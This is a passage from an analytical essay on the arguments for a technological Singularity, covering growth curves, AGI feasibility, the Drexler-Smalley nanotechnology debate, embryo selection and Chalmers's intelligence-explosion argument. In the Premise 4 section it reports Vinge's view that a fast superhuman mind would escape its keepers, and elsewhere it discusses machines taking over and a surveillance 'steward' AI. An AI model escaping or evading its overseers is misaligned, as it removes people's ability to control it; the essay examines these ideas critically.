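The exponential path reaches the threshold when $1.07^t = 10$, which gives $t = \ln 10/\ln 1.07 \approx 34$. The logarithmic path reaches it when $\ln(1+t) = 9$, so $t = e^9 - 1$, or about 8,100. Goertzel was therefore right that progress doesn't have to be exponential to reach the threshold. But the last path never passes 900, even though it rises forever. Premise 1 is therefore useful only if it means that progress will not level off short of the threshold, which Modis and others who think growth generally follows S-curves would dispute.

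The early years are a poor guide to which path the world is on. After ten years, the path that never reaches 1,000 is well ahead of the others. The logarithmic path stays ahead of the exponential one for about two decades, although it takes more than 8,000 years longer to reach 1,000.

Slow progress may also need something that cannot last. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a future in which machines never reach human level because of what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law." In this scenario, the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. But the idea has an interesting consequence. If hardware power grows exponentially, so that $H = H_0e^{gt}$, then

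$$\ln H = \ln H_0 + gt$$

and software improves by the same amount every year. That is linear progress, which by Goertzel's reasoning should get there eventually.

Suppose that hardware power doubles every two years and that these gains add 1 a year to the measure of capability. Reaching 1,000 then takes 450 doublings, which multiply hardware power by about $10^{135}$. Even the physical limits that Kurzweil accepted rule out such an increase, so the hardware would stop improving long before the software crossed the threshold. A slow but steady advance in capability may therefore depend on exponential growth in hardware, and Goertzel's point about linear progress holds only where it does not.

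A slow path also leaves more time for a collapse from which technology never recovers. If the chance of such a collapse is 1 in 1,000 each year, civilization has a 97 percent chance of avoiding one for the 34 years that the exponential path takes, a 41 percent chance over 900 years, and only about a 1-in-3,300 chance over 8,100. Temporary setbacks matter much less because the argument sets no deadline. Vinge agreed with Sandberg that even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress.

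### Premise 2: the technologies are within reach

Advocates' evidence that the technologies are possible comes largely from living things, since brains already think and cells already build with molecules. Goertzel worried that some unknown physical limit would get in the way. Vinge mentioned two specific arguments, both against thinking machines. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human understanding involves something no ordinary computer can do, and the philosopher John Searle that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

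Searle's argument threatens the premise less than Penrose's does, because a machine that understood nothing could still design better machines or medicines. If Penrose is right that the brain does something computers cannot, biologists might still be able to improve the brain. Yet Vinge wrote that if either critique was valid, there might never be a Singularity. He apparently did not expect biological improvements to be enough without thinking machines.

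Even if nothing rules the technologies out, they may be much harder to build than they look. At a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines ran in 1992, participants generally agreed that minds could exist without biology, but disagreed about how much hardware a mind needs. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain.

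Closing a gap of that size takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one every two years. Under the qualitative argument, this would only delay the Singularity. Vinge thought it could prevent it altogether, because hardware might become so difficult to design that progress would stop before machines were good enough to take over the work.

The premise is stronger than the argument requires. If molecular nanotechnology proved impossible, AGI or a biological route might still be enough. If superhuman intelligence proved impossible by any route, nanotechnology would have to bring about the Transcension without it, and both Vinge and Bostrom doubted that it could.

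### Premise 3: people will build them

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding one only ensures that someone else gets it first. Goertzel argued that each small step has practical benefits, that most people won't give up technologies they enjoy, and that the few who do won't change the course of events. He thought AGI would be especially hard to prevent because a small group could build it and affect the whole world. He thought re-engineering human biology would be harder to spread, since many people think it is a bad idea and are unlikely to change their minds.

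The argument from competition works well against a ban in one country, which would fall behind its rivals, but less well against a ban that all the major powers want and can enforce. Vinge expected progress to continue even if every government was in deadly fear of the result, but his reason was still that competitors would go ahead. His case is stronger over a longer timescale, because a single success at any time would defeat the ban. An ordinary treaty might not last through the centuries that slow progress could take.

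Goertzel himself described a more durable obstacle, which he called "AI Big Brother" or a "Singularity Steward." This would be an AGI somewhat smarter than people, built to keep human life roughly as it is. It would analyze surveillance data and stop anyone who tried to build self-modifying AI or machines that assemble molecules. He thought it would be easier to build than an AI meant to guide people through a Transcension, because its designers would not want it to improve itself.

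He disliked the idea but thought it plausibly achievable, and perhaps the best option if research showed self-modifying AI to be too dangerous. He also acknowledged that a steward might experiment slowly and permit a Transcension if the vast majority of people agreed. If they never agreed, the world would have AGI but no Transcension. More capable technology might be better at enforcing a decision not to go further.

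### Premise 4: at least one route leads past human intelligence

Vinge gave his four routes as a reason for confidence. Additional routes to a goal make reaching it more likely, unlike additional premises, which make a conclusion less likely. Suppose each route has a 30 percent chance of success. If the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others, all four fail with probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 76 percent. If instead a single obstacle determines whether they all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 30 percent.

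Vinge's account suggests that the routes are only partly independent, since he noted that three of them (waking computers, waking networks and close links between people and computers) depend on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together and the biological route is independent of them, the chance that at least one route succeeds is $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51 percent.

*What is the Singularity?* (2010), a short blog introduction, mentions "several independent technologies" that are heading toward smarter-than-human intelligence. It lists AI, brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and detailed brain scans followed by computer emulation. "Independent" seems to mean that any one of them would be enough if it became sophisticated enough. The 76 percent figure holds only if their chances of success are also independent, which does not follow.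 Brain scanning and brain-computer interfaces, for instance, both depend on how well researchers can observe living tissue.

In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) still called the broad range of projects one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise. His list now consisted of AI, intelligence amplification, computer networks combined with humanity, and "Digital Gaia," a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. Biology no longer had its own route, and all four routes on the list relied on computers.

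Vinge also described the routes as "concurrent and interacting." Their interaction raises the chance of each, because progress on one can help the rest, but it also makes them more likely to fail together. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom was more cautious than Vinge about timing. He thought several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence, but did not know which would do so first.

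Every route also depends on the assumption that minds can be much better than human ones. If the best human minds are already close to a natural ceiling, adding a fourth or fifth route does not strengthen the argument. Engineers could still make minds faster, and Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity." He thought that a mind a million times faster than its keepers would find a way to escape. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, though he could not say precisely how. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. Chislenko's example of fast insects raises the same doubt.

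Max More, another commenter in 1998, had no trouble believing in human-level AI but thought superintelligence was a much harder step. Vinge found this unusual, because most people he met doubted that machines could match humans but saw little difficulty in going further once they had.

### Premise 5: superhuman intelligence changes everything

The support for this premise is mostly analogy, as Vinge admitted. In 1993 he compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex animals about half a billion years ago, might be a better precedent. He expected as much variety and change within decades. Both comparisons show that new kinds of minds or bodies can transform the world, but not how much of ordinary human life would change or whether the newcomers would want to change it.

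Michael Nielsen, also commenting in 1998, thought that very intelligent machines might neither want to take over everything people care about nor be able to. He compared them and us to humans and bacteria, which can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth yet leave much of the other's world alone. Vinge accepted that humans and superhumans might share territory, and suggested that people might not recognize the new minds as intelligent. The novelist Gregory Benford expected superhumans to keep depending on everyone else for physical necessities, but Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure.

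If Nielsen is right, models of human affairs might keep working fairly well after superhuman intelligence arrives. Goertzel's steward challenges the premise even more, because it would be smarter than people and would use its intelligence to keep their lives much the same. Premise 5 therefore depends on what the new minds want and can do, as well as on how intelligent they are.

It also depends on what counts as a fundamental change. Goertzel complained that Kurzweil sometimes seemed to imagine a future much like the present, with "funkier technology," AI minds to talk to, and no death, disease or poverty. Kurzweil's future includes the technologies on Goertzel's list, so their disagreement is about how deeply those technologies would change the nature of mind. No measurement could settle that disagreement, because nobody has defined an "order of being" precisely enough.

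An advocate could reply that earlier models of the future already can't handle a world without death, or one managed by a machine. That makes premise 5 easier to defend but the conclusion less dramatic. Even some skeptics would accept this weaker version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought that few careful people would rule out much for later generations, and he challenged Vinge on the timing instead.

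## Why AGI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering were thought possible

Most of the support for the second premise, that the radical technologies are possible, comes from existence proofs. An existence proof is an argument that people can do something because nature already does it, or because at least one workable route is known. It doesn't depend on a trend, and it gives no date. Birds were as good a proof in the year 1000 as in 1900 that heavy objects can fly, but they didn't show whether people could build a flying machine or whether it would have to flap its wings. Advocates of AGI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering all want to go beyond the natural example, so they need a further argument, and most criticism has targeted that argument.

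### AGI and the human brain

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and evolved by natural selection, which has no foresight. If it thinks by purely physical means, at least one arrangement of matter can think. Advocates usually add that a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. In that case, some program could do whatever a brain does, at least by simulating it neuron by neuron. A faster computer would run the same mind faster, which Vinge counted as weak superhumanity.

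Penrose rejects the step from physics to computers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they can't be following such rules, and no computer can fully match them. He suspects that the brain uses undiscovered physics that computers cannot simulate.

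The usual reply to Penrose is that a mathematician can see the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows whether whatever rules their own brain follows are consistent, and since mathematicians make mistakes, those rules may well be inconsistent. Even if Penrose is right, the brain still shows that a machine using the same physics could be intelligent.

Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers convince the people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer would likewise understand nothing, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. But he assumes that the answers are good, so his argument doesn't rule out a computer that produces valid proofs.

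By 2026, AI programs had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes Penrose's limit hard to find in practice, though it doesn't refute his argument, which concerns what mathematicians can see in principle. Researchers still disagree about whether such programs count as AGI.

### Drexler's case for molecular machines

In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers, Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which is used to make flint axes, steel and computer chips, handles atoms by the trillion, while molecular technology would handle them individually.

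He cited the living cell as proof that this is possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify. It is therefore a programmable machine that builds complex molecules. Some bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped propeller with a reversible, variable-speed motor. This machinery doesn't need a living cell around it. Biologists had separated a ribosome into more than 50 molecules, mixed them in a test tube and obtained working ribosomes again.

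Drexler expected engineers to begin by designing new proteins. They would use protein machines to make parts from tougher materials, such as ceramics and diamond, and then use those parts to make better machines. Eventually they would have "assemblers" that could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" and build more assemblers.

Drexler answered several objections by pointing to cells. Heat makes molecules shake, yet the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because enzymes proofread the copy. Radiation breaks chemical bonds, but cells replace damaged parts. Evolution's failure to produce an assembler was harder to explain. Drexler replied that evolution works through small changes, and that life can't shut down for retooling as a factory can. That explains how assemblers could be possible but absent from nature. Their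 absence also means that no cell can prove they are possible, so Drexler needed calculations as well.

He supplied them in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew partly out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Here is a simple example of the kind of physics involved. Heat makes the tip of a tiny robot arm shake, and its typical displacement in any one direction is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}}$$

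where $k_B T$ is the thermal energy, about $4.1 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature, and $k_s$ is the stiffness of the arm. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, $\sigma$ is 0.02 nanometers, about an eighth of the distance between neighboring carbon atoms in diamond. At any given moment, the chance that the tip is more than 0.1 nanometers out of place in that direction is about one in a million. An arm four times as stiff shakes half as much, and the chance falls below one in $10^{22}$. Drexler had good reason to prefer diamond to protein.

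A calculation like this uses only established physics and doesn't predict when the technology will arrive. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, wrote in *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* that people can calculate how molecular machines will behave but can only guess how long it will take to develop them. Drexler's own guess, in 1986, was that these developments would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or between 1996 and 2036.

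### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He had become interested in nanotechnology by reading Drexler's book. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would not all fit because they too are made of atoms. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also argued that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off, which he called the sticky fingers problem.

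Baum (2003) introduced four letters between Drexler and Smalley in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbors. Enzymes and ribosomes also work this way, without fingers.

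Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, so they can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries."

Drexler answered that he had in mind a factory rather than a cell. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. He thought such a machine could carry out a million steps a second. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want." He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

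Drexler made the better argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticizing a design nobody had proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. His final objection was much stronger. Only experiments could show how many reactions would work, and there were hardly any to cite.

The physicist Philip Moriarty made a similar complaint soon afterward, in a comment on Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He wrote that IBM researchers had moved individual atoms with a microscope 15 years earlier, but that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the reaction steps outlined in *Nanosystems*.

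The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006. Drexler (2006) reports in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that its committee found that the speed and error rates of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence," and called for experiments. By then Drexler had long since given up on tiny self-copying machines, which he considered needlessly complex. He now proposed desktop factories, and wrote that a 10-kilogram one could make its own weight in products within hours.

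### Richard Jones and the design rules of biology

The physicist Richard Jones agreed that cells prove complex molecular machines are possible. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argued that the machines in cells work because they follow design rules quite different from Drexler's.

At the scale of a cell, water behaves like thick syrup. Physicists describe this with the Reynolds number,

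$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\eta}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the fluid, $\eta$ its viscosity, $v$ the speed of an object and $L$ its size. The number is about a million for a human swimmer and about a hundred-thousandth for a bacterium. A bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Molecules also bombard small objects constantly, which physicists call Brownian motion, and surfaces stick together strongly.

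Cells use molecular bombardment and stickiness. Proteins change shape as molecules strike them, and parts drift around until matching patches meet and stick. A rigid gear has to resist the same forces. Jones thought Drexler's approach broke no physical law but was the least likely route to succeed, because it worked against forces that nature uses.

The ribosome proves that soft machines can work in water, but Drexler's case for diamond machines depends on calculation alone. On his blog, Soft Machines, Jones wrote that *Nanosystems* contained no obvious errors, but that many vital components were still "black boxes" with unknown workings. He also responded to a forecast that a fabricator might be ready within a decade, calling it highly implausible.

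Drexler's defenders can partly answer Jones because the factories Drexler proposed would work in a sealed vacuum, with no water to slow or batter the machinery. The parts would still shake from their own heat, but engineers can calculate how much and make them stiffer. Friction may also be less of a problem than Jones feared. In 2004, Dutch physicists measured almost none between two graphite surfaces whose atoms didn't line up. But a robot that repaired cells inside the body would not be in a vacuum, so Jones's objection is strongest for the medical machines the Extropians hoped for.

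### What researchers have built since

In 1986, biochemists could not predict how a long protein chain would fold. Drexler argued that engineers could design proteins anyway, by choosing chains whose folding was easy to predict. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington proved him right in 2003 by making Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape unknown in nature. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began accurately predicting the shapes of most natural proteins 17 years later. Protein designers have since produced working enzymes, molecular axles and rotors, and a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022.

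DNA has also become a building material. Nadrian Seeman, a chemist at New York University, began designing DNA structures in the early 1980s. In 2006, Paul Rothemund of Caltech showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape about 100 nanometers across. Researchers in Munich later built a rotary motor made largely of DNA and a DNA arm that swings around in an electric field.

Nobody has built an assembler or a desktop nanofactory. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a simple artificial version of the ribosome, a molecular ring that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order. The ring takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds up to 20 a second, and it works only once because it removes the amino acids from the track as it goes. Physicists can place single atoms with a microscope, and in 2012 a group in Australia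 made a working transistor from a single phosphorus atom in silicon. But the microscope is enormous compared with what it builds, and it works very slowly.

Nearly all the progress so far has been in soft materials, which fits both Jones's expectations and the first stage of Drexler's route. The lack of hard machines is only weak evidence that they are impossible, because few people have tried to build them. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* complained that there had been little substantial effort since 2008 to settle the dispute.

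### Natural differences in human intelligence

Genetic engineering for higher intelligence was thought possible because some people are much more intelligent than others, partly due to their genes. Gwern, in the cost-benefit analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, attributes about half of the differences between people in the same environment to genes. For intelligence, that half comes from many variants, each with a tiny effect.

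Suppose 1,000 such variants had equal and independent effects, and everyone had an even chance of carrying the favorable version of each. The average person would have 500 favorable versions, with a standard deviation of about 16. Only about one person in the world would have 600 or more, and that person would still lack up to 400. Human genes could therefore combine in ways far outside the range chance has ever produced.

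Such a combination might not produce an extraordinary mind. Researchers measure the effects of variants in ordinary people, and those effects may not add together far outside the normal range. Variants that raise intelligence could also do harm when a person has too many of them.

Plant breeding gives some reason to think genetic engineering could raise human intelligence beyond its current range. Since 1896, researchers in Illinois have selected corn for the oil in its kernels, raising the oil content from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent, far above that of any plant they started with. However, a corn breeder can discard weak plants, and a kernel is much simpler than a brain.

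Cloning would avoid this uncertainty, because the donor's genes have already produced an exceptional person. But Gwern points out that a clone cannot be expected to exceed the donor. Cloning could produce more people of great ability, but not greater-than-human intelligence.

### How much embryo selection could achieve

Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) usually have several embryos, and a clinic can test the DNA of each before they choose one. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked what would happen if couples chose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. They expected the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

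The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}} \times e_n$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic predictor explains. The formula halves $R^2$ because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among siblings. The last term, $e_n$, is how many standard deviations above their average the best of $n$ random embryos is likely to be. For ten embryos it is 1.54.

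Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is equivalent to an $R^2$ of 50 percent. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then raise IQ by 11.5 points on average, according to a summary of their simulation in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

Later estimates are lower because real predictors explain much less. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev used a large study of siblings to estimate how good such a predictor could ever become. The last row of the table applies the formula to his figure for current scores.

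| Predictor | $R^2$ | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Gwern's upper limit for common variants | 33% | about 9 points |
| Gusev's upper limit from siblings | 14% | about 6 points |
| Current scores, according to Gusev | 4.9% | about 3.6 points |

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Gusev notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average.

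Even these figures are optimistic for most couples. Gwern puts the typical number of embryos at about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. After allowing for such losses in two groups of patients, he estimated average gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points with the best predictor available in 2016. Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 raises $e_n$ to 3.24, which only about doubles the gain.

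Shulman and Bostrom saw more potential in iterated embryo selection. Researchers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. They thought each generation might take six months or less. Because each round would start from the best embryos of the last, the gains would accumulate, as they did in the Illinois corn, and could become very large. This is the form of selection that might lead to greater-than-human intelligence.

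The main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers raised healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016. Work on human cells is much less advanced. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, got the eggs to discard about half of the chromosomes, and fertilized them. Most of the embryos stopped developing within days, and those that got further had abnormal chromosomes.

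### Embryo screening and editing today

Couples can already screen embryos for the genetic likelihood of common diseases and for traits such as height and educational attainment. At least one American company began offering IQ predictions in 2025. But fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, as *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports.

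A 2026 study of genetic scores for breast cancer, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, found that the scores usually differed only modestly between embryos. Choosing by genetic score instead of the usual quality grade typically changed the chosen embryo's score ranking by only 10 to 12 points. The researchers don't know whether that change would affect a child's health.

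Editing genes directly would avoid the limits that chance imposes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025 three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos for reproduction. That same year, several American start-ups were working on such editing and said their aim was to prevent disease.

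Intelligence is a much harder target than a disease with a single genetic cause. Even with the 1,000 equal variants imagined earlier, raising the genetic contribution by one standard deviation would take 16 correct edits. The real variants have unequal and mostly smaller effects. Researchers often can't tell which variant in a stretch of DNA causes an effect and which merely occurs alongside the causal one. Gwern notes that methods for editing embryos don't yet work for more than a few different edits at once, and that each edit may damage the cell.

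### The falling cost of DNA sequencing

Genetic engineering has had its own exponential curve. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price halved every 14 months on average. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in 2022.

Genome sequencing gained most of its advantage over Moore's law between mid-2007 and mid-2011, when new sequencing machines came into use and the price of sequencing a human genome fell from about $9 million to about $10,000. The price halved roughly every five months, the same pace that computing would need to meet Kurzweil's date of 2045. After mid-2011, it took about two and a half years to halve.

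Someone who extended the curve from 2001 would have correctly expected cheap genomes, which have been useful. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* credits lower costs with helping clinics develop tests that look for several kinds of genetic problem at once. Lower costs also let researchers collect the data on millions of people that they use to build their predictors.

Cheaper genome sequencing did not lead to genetically enhanced people. It increases the gain from embryo selection only indirectly, by making better predictors and larger numbers of embryos affordable. Even if sequencing were free, a couple with five embryos would still have only five to choose from.

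The missing steps, such as making human eggs from stem cells, have no such curve. Gwern found no clear trend to extrapolate in that research. He also warned that a technique that looks feasible may never be used. People once expected human cloning soon, but as far as anyone knows, no one has done it.

### Whether nanotechnology or superintelligence comes first

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom called superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important future technologies. He didn't know which would come first, but believed either would fairly soon lead to the other.

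In his argument, getting from superintelligence to nanotechnology takes one step, because a mind much better than ours should be able to work out quickly how to build molecular machines. Getting from nanotechnology to superintelligence takes two steps, because people would need both hardware and software.

Nanotechnology should make the hardware easy to build. Drexler calculated that a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of memory would fit in a box one micrometer wide. A liter has room for $10^{15}$ such boxes, though keeping them cool would be a serious problem.

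Bostrom favored software methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which he thought might succeed within a few years of the hardware becoming available. If they failed, people could scan outstanding human brains and run copies of them at higher speed. If that failed too, superintelligence would have to wait until someone solved the software problem.

Bostrom doubted that nanotechnology alone would bring a Singularity, but he expected it to make progress very fast by today's standards. He thought superintelligence alone might be enough. It could radically change important features of the world in a very short time, though it could not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

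Neural networks turned out to be the right approach, but they didn't need nanotechnology, because ordinary silicon chips became powerful enough. AI programs have also started to help with molecular engineering by predicting protein shapes and designing new proteins. But laboratories still have to make and test those designs, and even a superintelligence would have to work with the chemistry that exists. If Smalley was right that few reactions can be controlled by position alone, a superintelligence might discover this much sooner than people would, but it could not increase the number of such reactions.

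## The claim that intelligence can improve itself

Advocates who expect the change to be quick once it begins usually rely on the claim that intelligence can improve itself. Minds that can design minds would produce better ones, and those would design better ones still. This claim doesn't depend on trends in computing power, but it does require an assumption about how much each improvement helps with the next. Most of the debate since the 1990s has been about that assumption.

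### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

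He left out a step, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied that step in *The Singularity* (2010), arguing that a machine more intelligent than people could design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it could design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

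Chalmers then set out the whole argument with three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

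Each premise has an exception for what Chalmers called defeaters, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go further. He thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of motivation and active prevention.

He supported the first premise with existence proofs, mainly the brain and its evolution. He supported the second by arguing that people would probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, which is how companies improved their language models in the 2020s.

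The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's name for the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation of successors is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would.

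The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains from one generation to the next could shrink. In a 2012 reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new generation as better by at least a fixed amount, which excludes shrinking gains. That keeps the argument valid, but someone still has to show that such generations are possible. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

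His own evidence for the thesis was fairly thin. He pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. However, Turing also drew on other people's mathematics and engineering, and the computers he designed were not more intelligent than he was. The example therefore supports the claim that clever people can design much better tools more than it supports the claim that they can design much better minds.

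Chalmers also reported a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher teaches better than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, perhaps because a pupil's brain can absorb only so much. AI is different because its designers could replace the system that learns as well as what it is taught, but that difference is not part of the form of Good's argument.

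### What counts as an increase in intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of scale can decide whether its growth looks explosive. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives an example from chess. Each tenfold increase in a chess program's computing power raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, by roughly the same number of points, so exponential growth in hardware brings only linear growth in the rating. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so the odds grow exponentially.

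Chalmers accepted that his argument would fail on some scales of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one. He asked only for a scale that roughly fits people's ordinary judgments of intelligence. He also offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. If people can write programs that are better programmers than they are, and those programs can do the same, programming ability alone could explode. Other abilities would increase to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

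### How feedback affects the shape of growth

The equation that Sandberg discusses for knowledge works for intelligence too. Let $I$ be the intelligence of the machines that do the design work, with a starting value of 1:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k$$

Here $c$ sets the pace and $k$ expresses how strongly intelligence affects its own growth. When $k = 1$, the solution is $I = e^{ct}$. For any other value of $k$ it is

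$$I(t) = \left[1 - (k-1)ct\right]^{-1/(k-1)}$$

The table assumes that $c$ is 0.1 a year, so intelligence initially grows by 10 percent a year in every row.

| $k$ | After 10 years | After 20 years | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 | 3 | after 990 years |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | after 180 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | after 46 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | after 18 years |
| 2 | infinite | – | after 9.9 years |

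All the rows except the first have feedback. When $k$ is 0.5, more intelligent machines make faster progress, but each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before (8.3 years, then 11.7, and so on). When $k$ is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. The doublings come faster and faster only when $k$ is above 1, ending in a finite-time singularity.

Good's argument does not establish which row of the table applies, or whether any does. The gains that halve each time produce less growth than every row, because they run into a ceiling. But advocates do not need intelligence to become infinite. With $k$ at 0.5, it still increases a hundredfold, which would be enough for Goertzel's Transcension, although the increase takes 180 years, which is slow for an explosion.

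Felten made a similar point about exponential growth in a second post for CITP. His savings account grows exponentially at 1 percent a year, but he does not expect a "wealth explosion." Computing power has grown at about 60 percent a year, a total increase of roughly ten-billion-fold, and in his view even that has not fundamentally changed human existence. The savings account example rightly shows that exponential growth can be slow. Computing power is a weaker analogy because computers were tools that people used for most of that time, while Good's argument is about growth in the intelligence that does the inventing.

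### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power stayed on the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as more basic than its causes. Since engineers produce Moore's law, he reasoned, much faster engineers should speed it up.

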